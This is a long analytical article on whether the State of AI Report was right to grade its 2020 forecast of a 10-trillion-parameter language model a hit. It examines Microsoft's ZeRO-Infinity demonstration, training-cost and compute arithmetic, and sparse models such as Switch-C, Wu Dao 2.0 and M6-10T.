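# The State of AI Report's 2020 forecast of a 10-trillion-parameter language model

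## What the 2020 report predicted and how it was graded

The State of AI Report is an annual slide deck on research, talent, industry and politics in artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich, general partner of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, and Ian Hogarth, an angel investor who co-founded the concert service Songkick, produced its third edition in October 2020. Each edition closes with predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades "to keep us honest".

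Hogarth and Benaich (2020), in *State of AI Report*, made eight predictions for the year to October 2021. The first was that the race to build larger language models would produce a model with 10 trillion parameters. GPT-3, which was very large for its time, had 175 billion. A year later, Hogarth and Benaich (2021), in the next *State of AI Report*, graded the prediction "Yes" because Microsoft had demonstrated training at up to 32 trillion parameters. They still count it as a hit in their published scorecard of past predictions. The forecast is nonetheless easy to take for a failure, because the 2021 report also named Wudao, a Chinese system with 1.75 trillion parameters, as the largest language model in any language.

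A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers measure the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model, or mixture-of-experts model, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

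### Why 10 trillion looked possible

On one of the 2020 slides, "Welcome to the Billion Parameter club", Hogarth and Benaich plotted language models from 66 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, describes similar growth, from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and, in 2020, 17 billion. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier dense language model.

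Ten trillion parameters is 57 times GPT-3's 175 billion, but OpenAI had just made a bigger jump. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put the gap between the two at more than a hundredfold. Over about two years, language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 175 billion, a factor of 1,750, or roughly 42 a year. One more year at that rate would give a little over 7 trillion, quite close to the number that Hogarth and Benaich chose.

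Laboratories also had a reason to keep building larger models. Another slide covered scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Hogarth and Benaich concluded that bigger models, datasets and compute budgets "clearly drive performance", but that size and compute have to grow faster than performance does. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions of their model, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and also found fairly smooth gains with size on most tasks.

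In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues at Google (2020) had trained a model with more than 600 billion parameters to translate 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Ten trillion parameters was only about 17 times as many. The model was sparse, which helps to explain how it could have more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still be trained so quickly. Hogarth and Benaich gave it its own slide, which mentioned its "conditional computation" (the sparse part), and three slides later they described Google's translation work as a use of its "large language models". They evidently did not think a language model had to be dense.

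### The price of a parameter

The weak point in the case was money. Hogarth and Benaich's own slide on training costs gave a rule of thumb of about $1 per 1,000 parameters. At that rate, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have cost $10 billion.

However, the rule overestimates the cost of GPT-3, the only model to which the report applied it. It implies that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, cost $175 million to train. According to the same slide, GPT-3 could have cost "tens of millions", and experts thought $10 million was the likely budget. The rule's estimate is about 17 times that budget. *An Overview on Language Models* (2023), a later survey, lists GPT-3's training cost as over $4.6 million, which widens the gap.

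A likely source for the rule is *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020), a short paper from the company AI21 Labs. The paper put a single training run of Google's T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, at well above $1.3 million. The whole project, with two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of runs of small ones, might have cost Google $10 million, or 91 cents per 1,000 parameters. The paper's estimate for a model with 1.5 billion parameters was $1.6 million with tuning and repeated runs, which works out to almost the same rate, $1.07 per 1,000.

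If the rule came from here, it gives the cost of a whole research project, including failed attempts. A single run costs much less. T5's cost about 12 cents per 1,000 parameters, and at that rate GPT-3 would have cost $21 million. That fits "tens of millions" far better than $175 million does, so the report may have stated the project rate but calculated with the single-run rate.

| Price per 1,000 parameters | Basis | GPT-3 | 10 trillion parameters |
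|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Rule of thumb in Hogarth and Benaich | $175 million | $10 billion |
| $0.12 | One run of T5 at $1.3 million, from Sharir and colleagues | $21 million | $1.2 billion |
| $0.057 | GPT-3 at $10 million, from Hogarth and Benaich | $10 million | $571 million |
| $0.026 | GPT-3 at $4.6 million, from *An Overview on Language Models* | $4.6 million | $263 million |

The T5 and $4.6 million figures are floors, so the true costs on those two lines would be higher.

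Any price per parameter also assumes a certain amount of training data. Sharir and colleagues named three things that drive the cost: the size of the dataset, the size of the model, and the number of tokens processed in training. Multiplying GPT-3's cost by 57 assumes that a model 57 times larger would be trained on no more text than GPT-3 was, and training it on more would raise the cost further.

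The estimated cost therefore runs from a few hundred million dollars to $10 billion, and somebody had to decide to build the model, pay for it and finish it within twelve months. Even the lowest estimate is 26 times the budget that the authors thought likely for GPT-3. In 2023 they predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and a year later they graded that a miss. The slides strongly suggest that laboratories wanted bigger models, but they give little reason to think that anyone was about to pay for one this large.

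### Two wordings and a "Yes"

The forecast is listed first on the 2020 predictions slide. Hogarth and Benaich wrote, "The race to build larger language models continues and we see the first 10 ..." In the table of grades a year later, they restated it as "The first 10 trillion parameter dense model."

The authors also shortened several of the other predictions to fit the table, dropping examples and subordinate clauses. The 10-trillion-parameter prediction is the only one of the eight to which they added a condition, and they gave no reason for adding it.

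Adding "dense" makes the forecast harder to meet, because it rules out models like Google's translator, which store many parameters but use few of them at a time. Leaving out the language-model race makes it easier to meet, because a 10-trillion-parameter model of any kind would now count, while the 2020 sentence is most naturally read as predicting a language model. The authors therefore graded a sentence they had not published, though it would be hard to call the rewording self-serving, since the added word made the forecast harder to meet.

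The State of AI Report graded the forecast "Yes", on a scale of "Yes", "Sort of" and "No", citing Microsoft's demonstration that it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters. It added that "it is unclear if these can learn better representations than existing large models."

That is a real concession, but it doesn't address whether Microsoft had produced a model at all. Its demonstration of software called ZeRO-Infinity showed that hardware and software could execute training steps at a given size, without producing a finished model. In the glossary at the front of both editions, Hogarth and Benaich define a model as what comes out once an algorithm has trained on data. By that definition, a run that stops after a few steps has produced at most the beginnings of a model. They could have given the prediction the middle grade, as they did in the same table for their prediction that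 Alibaba's AI lab would shut down, when the lab had instead fizzled out in a restructuring.

The "Yes" is hard to reconcile with the claim that Wudao, with 1.75 trillion parameters, was the largest language model in any language. If a 32-trillion-parameter language model existed in October 2021, Wudao was not the largest. Both can be right only if Microsoft's demonstration did not count as a language model, in which case it satisfied the prediction as worded in 2021 but not as worded in 2020.

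The 2021 State of AI Report covered the prediction of a 10-trillion-parameter model only in its line in the table. The other four 2020 predictions graded "Yes" each got at least one slide of their own, on vision transformers, AlphaFold 2, drug-discovery companies going public, and NVIDIA's stalled purchase of the chip designer Arm.

### The scorecard today

The current scorecard is part of the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a web page that also collects readers' votes on new forecasts. It repeats the prediction in its 2020 wording, grades it "Hit", and gives one line of evidence: "Microsoft demonstrated training of models up to 32 trillion parameters." It omits the earlier caveat, and its description of the evidence is slightly stronger than in 2021, when the claim was that Microsoft had shown it *can* train such models.

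The State of AI Report sets out its grading rules on a companion page. The authors grade the predictions themselves and promise that the original wording is "never edited after publication" and that verdicts are "never quietly revised". *State of AI Report 2020* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2020), a page about that year's edition, states the same principle: "The original conditions define the call."

Judged by the scorecard alone, the State of AI Report has kept its promise here. The 2020 wording is intact, and "Hit" is just the new name for "Yes". The 2021 table is the exception, but the scorecard doesn't mention it. The report is more open about a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of AI chips, noting that the 2024 deck broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". However, it also displays the prediction with the broadened wording, which is hard to reconcile with the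 promise. The entry for the 10-trillion-parameter model has no such note about "dense".

The missing caveat matters more, because the authors tell readers who find a grade generous that "the evidence to disagree is on the page". For this forecast, the best reason for doubt they ever gave is in a 2021 slide deck instead.

The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, a page celebrating the best predictions, includes three of the five hits from 2020 but not this one. The omission is another sign of lukewarmness, but a faint one, because the page also leaves out the AlphaFold prediction.

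The State of AI Report graded its own 2020 predictions as 5 hits, 1 partial and 2 misses, a success rate of 69% if a partial counts as half a hit. Across all 69 predictions graded since 2018, there are 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is 48% counting only full hits and 57% with half credit for partials. Changing the grade of the 10-trillion-parameter forecast would affect these rates as follows.

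| Grade for the 10-trillion forecast | 2020, half credit | All years, hits only | All years, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (as published) | 68.8% | 47.8% | 57.2% |
| Partial | 62.5% | 46.4% | 56.5% |
| Miss | 56.3% | 46.4% | 55.8% |

If the prediction is graded a miss, the 2020 score falls from 69% to 56%, and 2020 drops from the second-best of the eight years to the fifth. The overall strict hit rate falls only from 48% to 46%. The middle row shows the result for a partial, which the authors define as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". Anyone who accepts that Microsoft reached the size but doubts that it produced a model would probably choose this grade.

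Before the grades came out, 31 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, estimated how many of the eight predictions Hogarth and Benaich would judge true. The question, *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), took forecasts in November and December 2020. The median estimate was 4.0, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 3.0 and 4.95. The result was 5. Had Hogarth and Benaich graded the 10-trillion forecast "No", the result would have matched the median. Because the forecasters were predicting Hogarth and Benaich's decisions, the result is not an independent check on whether those decisions were sound.

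No outside grader appears to have called the forecast a miss. The closest thing to an independent ruling is on a different forecast on the same site. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) asked about a model ten times larger, with a much longer deadline and no requirement that the model be dense or a language model. It resolved "Yes" on March 28, 2022, about half a year after the State of AI Report's forecast period had ended. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), a stricter version with the same deadline, followed in January 2023. While it was still open, its 35 forecasters put the chance at 28%.

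## What Microsoft's 32-trillion-parameter demonstration showed

A Microsoft team introduced ZeRO-Infinity, the software behind the forecast's "Yes" grade, in April 2021. It lets a cluster train neural networks far too large for the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) reported in *ZeRO-Infinity* that they ran a model with 32 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs. The best earlier method ran out of memory at about 650 billion parameters on the same hardware.

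### Why memory was the obstacle

Training a model takes much more memory than storing it. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the software computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters. The usual optimizer, Adam, also stores two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

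Engineers do most of the arithmetic with 2-byte versions of the parameters and gradients, and keep 4-byte copies of both so that rounding doesn't swallow small updates. Adam's averages take another 4 bytes each. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, a paper on a later Microsoft model, set out the sum for one parameter:

(2 + 4) for the parameter + (2 + 4) for its gradient + (4 + 4) for Adam = 20 bytes

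Rajbhandari and colleagues also counted 20 bytes per parameter, so 10 trillion parameters would need 200 terabytes. Each NVIDIA V100 GPU in their cluster has 32 gigabytes of memory, so even 1,536 of them hold only about 48 terabytes. *ZeRO* (2019), an earlier paper on the same line of software, counted 16 bytes per parameter, which would still require 160 terabytes.

Training also produces activations, the intermediate results that the software reuses to compute the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that the activations of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take up 24 terabytes on each 16-GPU machine. The standard remedy is to save only a few of them and recompute the rest, which reduces this to 0.76 terabytes but adds about a third to the computation.

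### How ZeRO-Infinity got around it

The first step is to stop storing duplicate data. When many GPUs train one model on different batches of text, the simplest method gives each GPU a full copy of the model's parameters, gradients and optimizer data. ZeRO, the system that ZeRO-Infinity extends, gives each GPU only a slice of these, and the GPUs send one another the pieces they need. This increases communication between GPUs by up to 50%.

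Splitting alone can't fit 200 terabytes into 48 terabytes, so ZeRO-Infinity also uses other kinds of memory. Each machine in the cluster, an NVIDIA DGX-2, had 16 GPUs with half a terabyte of memory in total, 1.5 terabytes of CPU memory, and 28 terabytes of solid-state drives. The slices can go on the drives and the saved activations in CPU memory.

Drives are slow, however. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated the cost of waiting for data with a simple formula:

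efficiency = (a × b) / (a × b + p)

Here *a* is the number of FLOPs the GPU performs for each byte it receives, *b* is the number of bytes it receives per second, and *p* is its speed when it never waits for data, about 70 trillion FLOPs per second. For parameters and gradients, *a* equals the number of tokens each GPU processes per step. With one sequence of 1,024 tokens and a single 12-gigabyte-per-second link to the drives, efficiency is about 15%, and it passes 50% if the bandwidth rises to 70 gigabytes per second.

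ZeRO-Infinity raises the speed by reading in parallel. In the older design, each layer was assigned to a single GPU and had to come through that GPU's link while the other links sat idle. ZeRO-Infinity splits every layer across all the GPUs, which fetch their pieces at the same time and then assemble the layer over the fast connections between them. The drives in each machine deliver about 25 gigabytes per second in total, and every machine added increases the combined speed.

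The software also fetches data before the GPUs need it. It records the order of the model's operations. While the GPUs run one operation, the software assembles the parameters for the next, copies those for the second operation ahead from CPU memory to the GPUs, and reads those for the third from the drives. If these steps finish in time, the GPUs rarely wait for data.

A single layer can still be too big for a GPU. The 10-trillion-parameter model represented each token with 65,536 numbers, and at that width the largest operation in a layer needs about 64 gigabytes for its parameters and gradients, twice what a V100 holds. ZeRO-Infinity splits the operation into tiles and runs them one after another, which gives the same result. To test this, the team broke up a GPU's free memory into 2-gigabyte chunks and trained a one-layer model. The widest layer that would run had about 8,000 numbers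 per token without tiling and about 65,000 with 16 tiles.

### Where the 32 trillion comes from

The cluster had 32 machines with 28 terabytes of drive space each, or 896 terabytes in total. 32 trillion parameters need 640 terabytes at 20 bytes each, so they fit.

In fact they may fit exactly. In the company's announcement, Microsoft's *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed*, the drive space is given as 20 *usable* terabytes per machine. That is room for one trillion parameters, and 32 machines have room for 32 trillion. The number looks very much like the point at which the drives were full. It measures storage, and a company with 100 such machines could presumably have announced 100 trillion. (Microsoft did project that a hundred machines could train more than that.)

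Microsoft labeled the 32-trillion point on its chart as a measured run, and only the points for larger clusters as projections. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues say in their slides about the software, *DL training and inference optimization library towards speed and scale*, that the same run would have taken about 25,000 GPUs without the drives.

### What the team measured

The test models were dense and had the same general design as GPT-3. At 500 billion parameters, ZeRO-Infinity was about as fast as the best existing method, even though it was built to work from drives. For larger models, Rajbhandari and colleagues reported speeds of up to 49 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU. The speed fell to 43 trillion at 10 trillion parameters and 34 trillion at 20 trillion parameters. They attributed the drop to small batches, which were needed because CPU memory had too little room for the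 saved activations.

Microsoft gave no speed for the 32-trillion-parameter model. Its other headline figure, more than 25 petaFLOPs (thousand trillion FLOPs) per second across the cluster, requires 49 teraFLOPs per second on each of the 512 GPUs. At 10 trillion parameters, the cluster's speed had already fallen to 22 petaFLOPs per second, so the size and speed records almost certainly come from different runs.

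The paper's main table of test set-ups ends at 20 trillion parameters. The appendix adds configurations for smaller experiments on individual features, the largest with 1 trillion parameters. Neither gives the number of layers, the width or the batch size of the 32-trillion-parameter model, and the paper doesn't report how many steps that model ran. The paper also names no training data set for any of the large models and presents no loss curve (a plot of the model's error during training), test scores or finished model.

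The paper's purpose did not require a fully trained model. A dense model performs the same arithmetic on real text as on random characters, so a few training steps on any input are enough to show that the software works and how fast it runs. Such a run demonstrates the system but does not produce a trained model, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps on real text to bring the error down.

### Twenty-six years

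The distance between the two is a matter of arithmetic. Processing one token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter to make a prediction and another 4 to compute the gradients. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would need

6 × 10^13 parameters × 3 × 10^11 tokens = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOPs

where the 6 is the number of FLOPs per parameter per token. At 43 teraFLOPs per second each, 512 GPUs perform 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs per second. They would finish in about 820 million seconds, or 26 years.

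Even that estimate is probably too low. ZeRO-Infinity saves memory by recomputing activations, so Rajbhandari and colleagues count 8 FLOPs per parameter per token. If the measured speeds include this recomputation, as seems likely, the estimate rises to 35 years.

| Parameters | Speed per GPU (teraFLOPs per second) | Years at 6 FLOPs | Years at 8 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 43 | 26 | 35 |
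| 20 trillion | 34 | 66 | 87 |
| 32 trillion | 34 (assumed) | 105 | 140 |

In the 10-trillion-parameter test, each GPU handled two sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a step covered about a million tokens and would have taken roughly an hour. At that rate, measuring the speed takes an afternoon, but training on 300 billion tokens takes about 286,000 steps.

Rajbhandari and colleagues acknowledged that training models with tens of trillions of parameters in a reasonable time "still requires massive leaps in compute". Microsoft said that finishing a 30-trillion-parameter model could require 100 times more computing performance and correspondingly faster connections. This is consistent with the table, since a hundredfold speedup would reduce a century of training to a year.

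*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), a paper on a rival approach that keeps the model in GPU memory, noted that training a very large model on a few GPUs could take "thousands of years". That is about right for one of Microsoft's own examples, a trillion-parameter model on a single GPU. At 43 teraFLOPs per second, training it on the amount of text used to train GPT-3 would take between 1,300 and 1,800 years.

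More hardware would have helped, but not enough to meet the forecast's deadline. The Megatron-LM paper estimated that 3,072 of NVIDIA's newer A100 GPUs could train a trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens in 84 days. If the same cluster could have kept up its speed at 10 trillion parameters, training on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would have taken about a year and a half. The forecast allowed one year, and half of that had passed when ZeRO-Infinity appeared.

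### Does the demonstration earn the grade?

There is a reasonable case that the demonstration fulfilled the forecast. Memory was a barrier to models of this size, and ZeRO-Infinity removed it. The models were also dense, as the wording that Hogarth and Benaich graded requires. The 10- and 20-trillion-parameter runs have published configurations and speeds, so the claim to have passed 10 trillion doesn't depend on the 32-trillion run, which is thinly documented.

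Microsoft released the software, ZeRO-Infinity, as open source, and engineers still use it. *GreedySnake* (2025), a paper on a competing system, describes it as widely deployed and production-grade. However, *SuperOffload* (2025) found that it ran well behind more recent methods, staying below 50 teraFLOPs per second on a much newer NVIDIA chip. One of its main uses has always been to let people with a few GPUs fine-tune a large model, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular task. Fine-tuning needs far less computation than training a model from scratch.

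The case against counting the demonstration is that Microsoft had shown a capability rather than the model the forecast called for. Microsoft worded its announcement fairly carefully, claiming "the system capability to train" a model with over 30 trillion parameters. About 18 months earlier, *ZeRO* had made the same distinction for a model with 1 trillion parameters. The software could fit the model on existing hardware and run it efficiently, but training it to the end would probably take more than a year.

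A large model that Microsoft did train shows what the demonstration lacked. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft built with NVIDIA, is a dense language model with 530 billion parameters, and three of the five people who wrote the ZeRO-Infinity paper also worked on it. Smith and colleagues list its 15 data sets and report that it trained on 270 billion tokens. Its error on held-out text fell from 3.15 after the first billion tokens to 1.85 at the end, and they compare its scores on eight language tasks with those of earlier models. A 10-trillion-parameter model would have needed at least a month on the 512-GPU cluster to get through even its first billion tokens.

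Microsoft announced that model on October 11, 2021, the day before Hogarth and Benaich published their "Yes". *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2021) called it the largest "monolithic transformer language model trained to date", where monolithic means dense. This is awkward for the grade, because Microsoft evidently didn't think it had already trained a model 60 times larger.

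## Sparse models and the trillion-parameter claims of 2021 and 2022

Microsoft needed the word "monolithic" because several sparse models had passed a trillion parameters by October 2021. One of them, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 10 trillion and came out four days before Hogarth and Benaich published their grades. Whether such a model fulfills the forecast depends partly on how much a parameter in a sparse model contributes compared with one in a dense model.

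### Routing tokens to experts

A typical language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a sparse model, engineers replace the feed-forward network in some or all layers with many separate ones, the experts, and add a small router. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, a paper from Google, describe the routing, which works like this:

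1. The router multiplies the token's current representation, a list of numbers, by a table of trained parameters. This gives one score for each expert.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. An expert's weight is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all the experts.
3. The token goes to the expert with the highest weight, or in some designs to the top few. The other experts do nothing for this token.
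4. The layer multiplies the expert's output by its weight. If several experts processed the token, the layer adds up their weighted outputs.

Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which give them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A Switch Transformer, Google's version of the design, sends the token only to the first expert and multiplies the result by 0.64. The router learns through this multiplication, because the weight changes smoothly and so provides a gradient for training, which the choice of expert does not. Fedus and colleagues found that a router could learn using one expert's output per token, although earlier researchers had thought it needed to compare at least two.

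A router can also send too many tokens to the same few experts. Each expert therefore processes at most a fixed number of tokens per batch, and any surplus tokens skip the layer. To keep the surplus small, Fedus and colleagues added a penalty to the training error that is lowest when all experts get equal shares of the tokens. Typically, less than 1% of tokens skipped the layer.

Adding experts makes the model bigger but barely changes the work per token, because each layer still uses only one expert per token. The only extra work is computing the router's scores for the added experts. Fedus and colleagues started from a dense model with 223 million parameters and added experts until it had 14.7 billion, 66 times as many. The error on the training task, predicting missing words, fell as follows.

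| Total parameters | Error |
|---|---|
| 223 million (dense) | 1.636 |
| 1.1 billion | 1.505 |
| 2.0 billion | 1.474 |
| 3.8 billion | 1.444 |
| 7.4 billion | 1.432 |
| 14.7 billion | 1.427 |

The extra parameters reduce the error, even though the model doesn't use most of them on any given token. But the first fivefold increase cut the error by 0.131, and the last doubling cut it by only 0.005.

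A sparse model thus has two sizes, its total parameter count and its active parameter count, and the total can be much larger. Ling-1T, a recent model, has a trillion parameters in total but uses about 50 billion of them on each token, according to *Ling 2.0 and Ling-1T*.

### More parameters, less computation

Google's largest Switch Transformer, Switch-C, appeared in January 2021 with 1.571 trillion parameters. Nearly all of them are in its experts. The model has two stacks of 15 layers, one for the input text and one for the output, with 2,048 experts in every layer. Each expert consists of two tables of 2,080 × 6,144 numbers:

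2 × 15 layers × 2,048 experts × 2 × 2,080 × 6,144 = 1.57 trillion

A pass through both stacks uses one expert per layer, or about 770 million expert parameters. Attention adds roughly the same number. By this estimate, about 1.5 billion parameters, or one in a thousand, are active. Switch-C therefore uses about a hundredth as many parameters per pass as GPT-3, although it has nine times as many in total.

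The paper's two best-known speed gains, sevenfold and fourfold, come from different comparisons. A small model with 64 experts per sparse layer matched a dense model's error in a seventh of the time on the same 32 TPU cores. It was 2.5 times as fast as a larger dense model that did 3.5 times as much computation per token. Switch-C reached a given error four times as fast as the dense T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, with the same compute budget.

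Fedus and colleagues also built Switch-XXL, a sparse model with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters. It has fewer but much larger experts, so it does about seven times as much computation per sequence of text as Switch-C, and the same amount as T5-XXL.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per sparse layer | FLOPs per sequence | Error after 500,000 steps | SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | none | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 | |
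| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 64 | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 | 89.6 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 2,048 | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 | 87.7 |

Switch-XXL, the smaller sparse model, had the lower error on the training task and the higher score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Fedus and colleagues called the SQuAD result an anomaly, because the two models' errors were similar, and wrote that it pointed to a "poorly understood dependence" between test scores, computation per token and parameter count. Switch-C had the advantage of training without trouble, while Switch-XXL was sometimes unstable.

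The paper's wider tests cover only Switch-XXL, and the results are mixed. After training on about half as much text as T5-XXL, Switch-XXL answered more trivia questions correctly (47.5% against 42.9%) but scored lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (87.5 against 89.3).

Comparing Switch-C with T5-XXL gives a rough idea of how much sparse parameters improve a model. Switch-C has about 140 times as many parameters, and after 500,000 steps its error was 0.052 lower. T5-XXL's error had fallen by exactly that much during the second half of its training. That's a good result for a model doing a seventh of the computation, but a much smaller gain than 140 times the parameters would suggest. Switch-C's 1.6 trillion parameters therefore shouldn't be compared directly with GPT-3's 175 billion.

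### What Beijing announced

On June 1, 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that it had broken Switch Transformer's record of 1.6 trillion. *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, published by Tsinghua University, where project leader Jie Tang is a professor, repeated the developers' statement that Wu Dao had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Because Wu Dao was sparse and GPT-3 was dense, their parameter counts are a poor guide to how the two models compare.

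At the launch, BAAI showed Wu Dao writing poems and essays, answering questions, captioning pictures and generating images (Du, 2021, *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion*). The institute also claimed several benchmark wins, but these were for much smaller models released under the same name. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 Chinese models, describes Wu Dao 2.0 as a series of models. It lists CogView, which BAAI said had beaten OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, at 4 billion parameters. CPM-2, the language model in the series, has a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a sparse one with 198 billion.

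Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, and they concluded that its capabilities are hard to assess. BAAI did publish a paper and open code for FastMoE, the software behind the model, but they are not evidence of what the model could do. FastMoE was still a real contribution because it let researchers train sparse models on ordinary GPUs, while Google's system had been tied to Google's own chips.

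The developers were fairly modest about sparse models. In a July 2021 interview, Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0*, Tang said there was no guarantee that adding parameters through experts would make a model perform better. Jiaao He, who led the development of FastMoE, said the general ability of such models was "still unclear". Tang also said FastMoE did not yet support balancing the load among experts.

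This weakens the 2021 State of AI Report's description of Wu Dao as the largest language model in any language, because the report relied on an announcement and ranked a sparse model by its total parameters. It doesn't directly affect the 10-trillion forecast, since Wu Dao was far too small.

### Ten trillion, four days before the grades

Alibaba's model reached the size in the forecast. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports training a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters on 512 NVIDIA V100 GPUs in about 10 days. Ding and Xiao date the release to October 8, 2021.

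The size follows from the model's dimensions. It has 48 layers with 10,240 experts each, and every expert has two tables of 1,024 × 9,984 numbers:

48 layers × 10,240 experts × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 = 10.05 trillion

Lin and colleagues sorted the experts into 80 groups, which they call prototypes, so a token probably went to more than one expert per layer. They don't give the number of active parameters. They trained without the load-balancing penalty, saying it had little effect on quality.

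Training had two stages. In the first, all 48 layers shared one layer's parameters. The model did the computation of a 48-layer network but stored only about 209 billion expert parameters, few enough to fit on 256 GPUs without using CPU memory. In the second stage, the team gave each layer an identical copy of the shared parameters, which brought the total to 10 trillion, and then let the copies train separately.

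The second stage was much slower, because the parameters no longer fitted on the GPUs and the software had to keep moving them to and from CPU memory. (Microsoft's ZeRO-Infinity works on the same principle.) A step took 14 seconds in the first stage and about 180 seconds in the second. Lin and colleagues report 15,000 steps in all but not how many belonged to each stage. The split can be estimated from the total time. If *n* is the number of second-stage steps, then

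14 × (15,000 − n) + 180 × n = 864,000 seconds (10 days)

which gives *n* ≈ 3,900. "About 10 days" is a loose figure, and anything from 9 to 11 days would put *n* between 3,400 and 4,500. So all 10 trillion parameters trained separately for roughly a quarter of the steps, though those steps took up about eight of the ten days.

Each GPU handled 8 samples per step, so 3,900 steps on 512 GPUs covered about 16 million samples. If each sample had 512 tokens, the length the team used in smaller experiments, the model trained on about 8 billion tokens, far fewer than GPT-3's 300 billion.

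Ding and Xiao put M6-10T's training compute at 5.5 × 10^21 FLOPs, compared with about 3.2 × 10^23 for GPT-3. By these figures, M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about one fifty-seventh of the compute. The estimate is probably rough, because Ding and Xiao list the same number for an earlier Alibaba model with 1 trillion parameters. But the true figure can't be much higher. At 49 teraFLOPs per second, the best speed that Microsoft measured on V100s, 512 GPUs could have performed only 2.2 × 10^22 FLOPs in ten days, or 7% of GPT-3's total.

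During training, M6-10T's error on Alibaba's own data fell faster than in a comparison run that trained all 10 trillion parameters separately from the start. The comparison run completed only 1,300 steps in about three days. M6-10T also learned faster per sample than Alibaba's 1-trillion-parameter model. However, Lin and colleagues gave no test scores for M6-10T and left open whether its lower error would lead to better results on practical tasks.

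The team did test the two-stage method on a dense model with 1.4 billion parameters. With the same training time, the two-stage version reached a perplexity (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 23.6 on Wikipedia text, against 26.8 for a version trained in the ordinary way. But the team's model with 350 million parameters scored 16.6. The larger model needed longer training to match that, at 16.5, and it remained slightly behind on a summarization test. The method saves training time, but this test gives no evidence that it makes a big model worth having.

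M6-10T still fits the forecast's 2020 wording better than the Microsoft demonstration that Hogarth and Benaich cited. It has more than 10 trillion parameters, it appeared before they graded the forecast, and it learned something from real data. It can reasonably be called a language model even though it trained on images as well as text, because its training tasks were to continue text, repair damaged text and write captions, which all produce language.

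M6-10T doesn't count under the 2021 wording, which requires a dense model. There is no evidence that Hogarth and Benaich had M6-10T in mind when they added that condition.

### Trained and trainable

The next jump came in April 2022, when a team from Tsinghua University, BAAI, Alibaba and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab presented BaGuaLu, a system for training sparse models on the whole of China's New Generation Sunway supercomputer. Two sizes circulate for it, one 12 times the other. Ding and Xiao list BaGuaLu at 14.5 trillion parameters and add that it was "able to train up to 174T".

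The larger number makes the smaller one easy to overlook. Elsewhere in the same study, Ding and Xiao write that the alliance trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, which reports a capability as if it were a completed training run.

Even the 14.5 trillion figure calls for some caution. Ding and Xiao name the data set the developers used, Alibaba's M6-Corpus, which has 1.9 terabytes of images and 292 gigabytes of text. But they don't give BaGuaLu's training time or compute, though they do for many other models. The project's main aim was to fit the software to the machine, so BaGuaLu may be closer to a systems demonstration than to a finished model. It also came about six months after the forecast's deadline.

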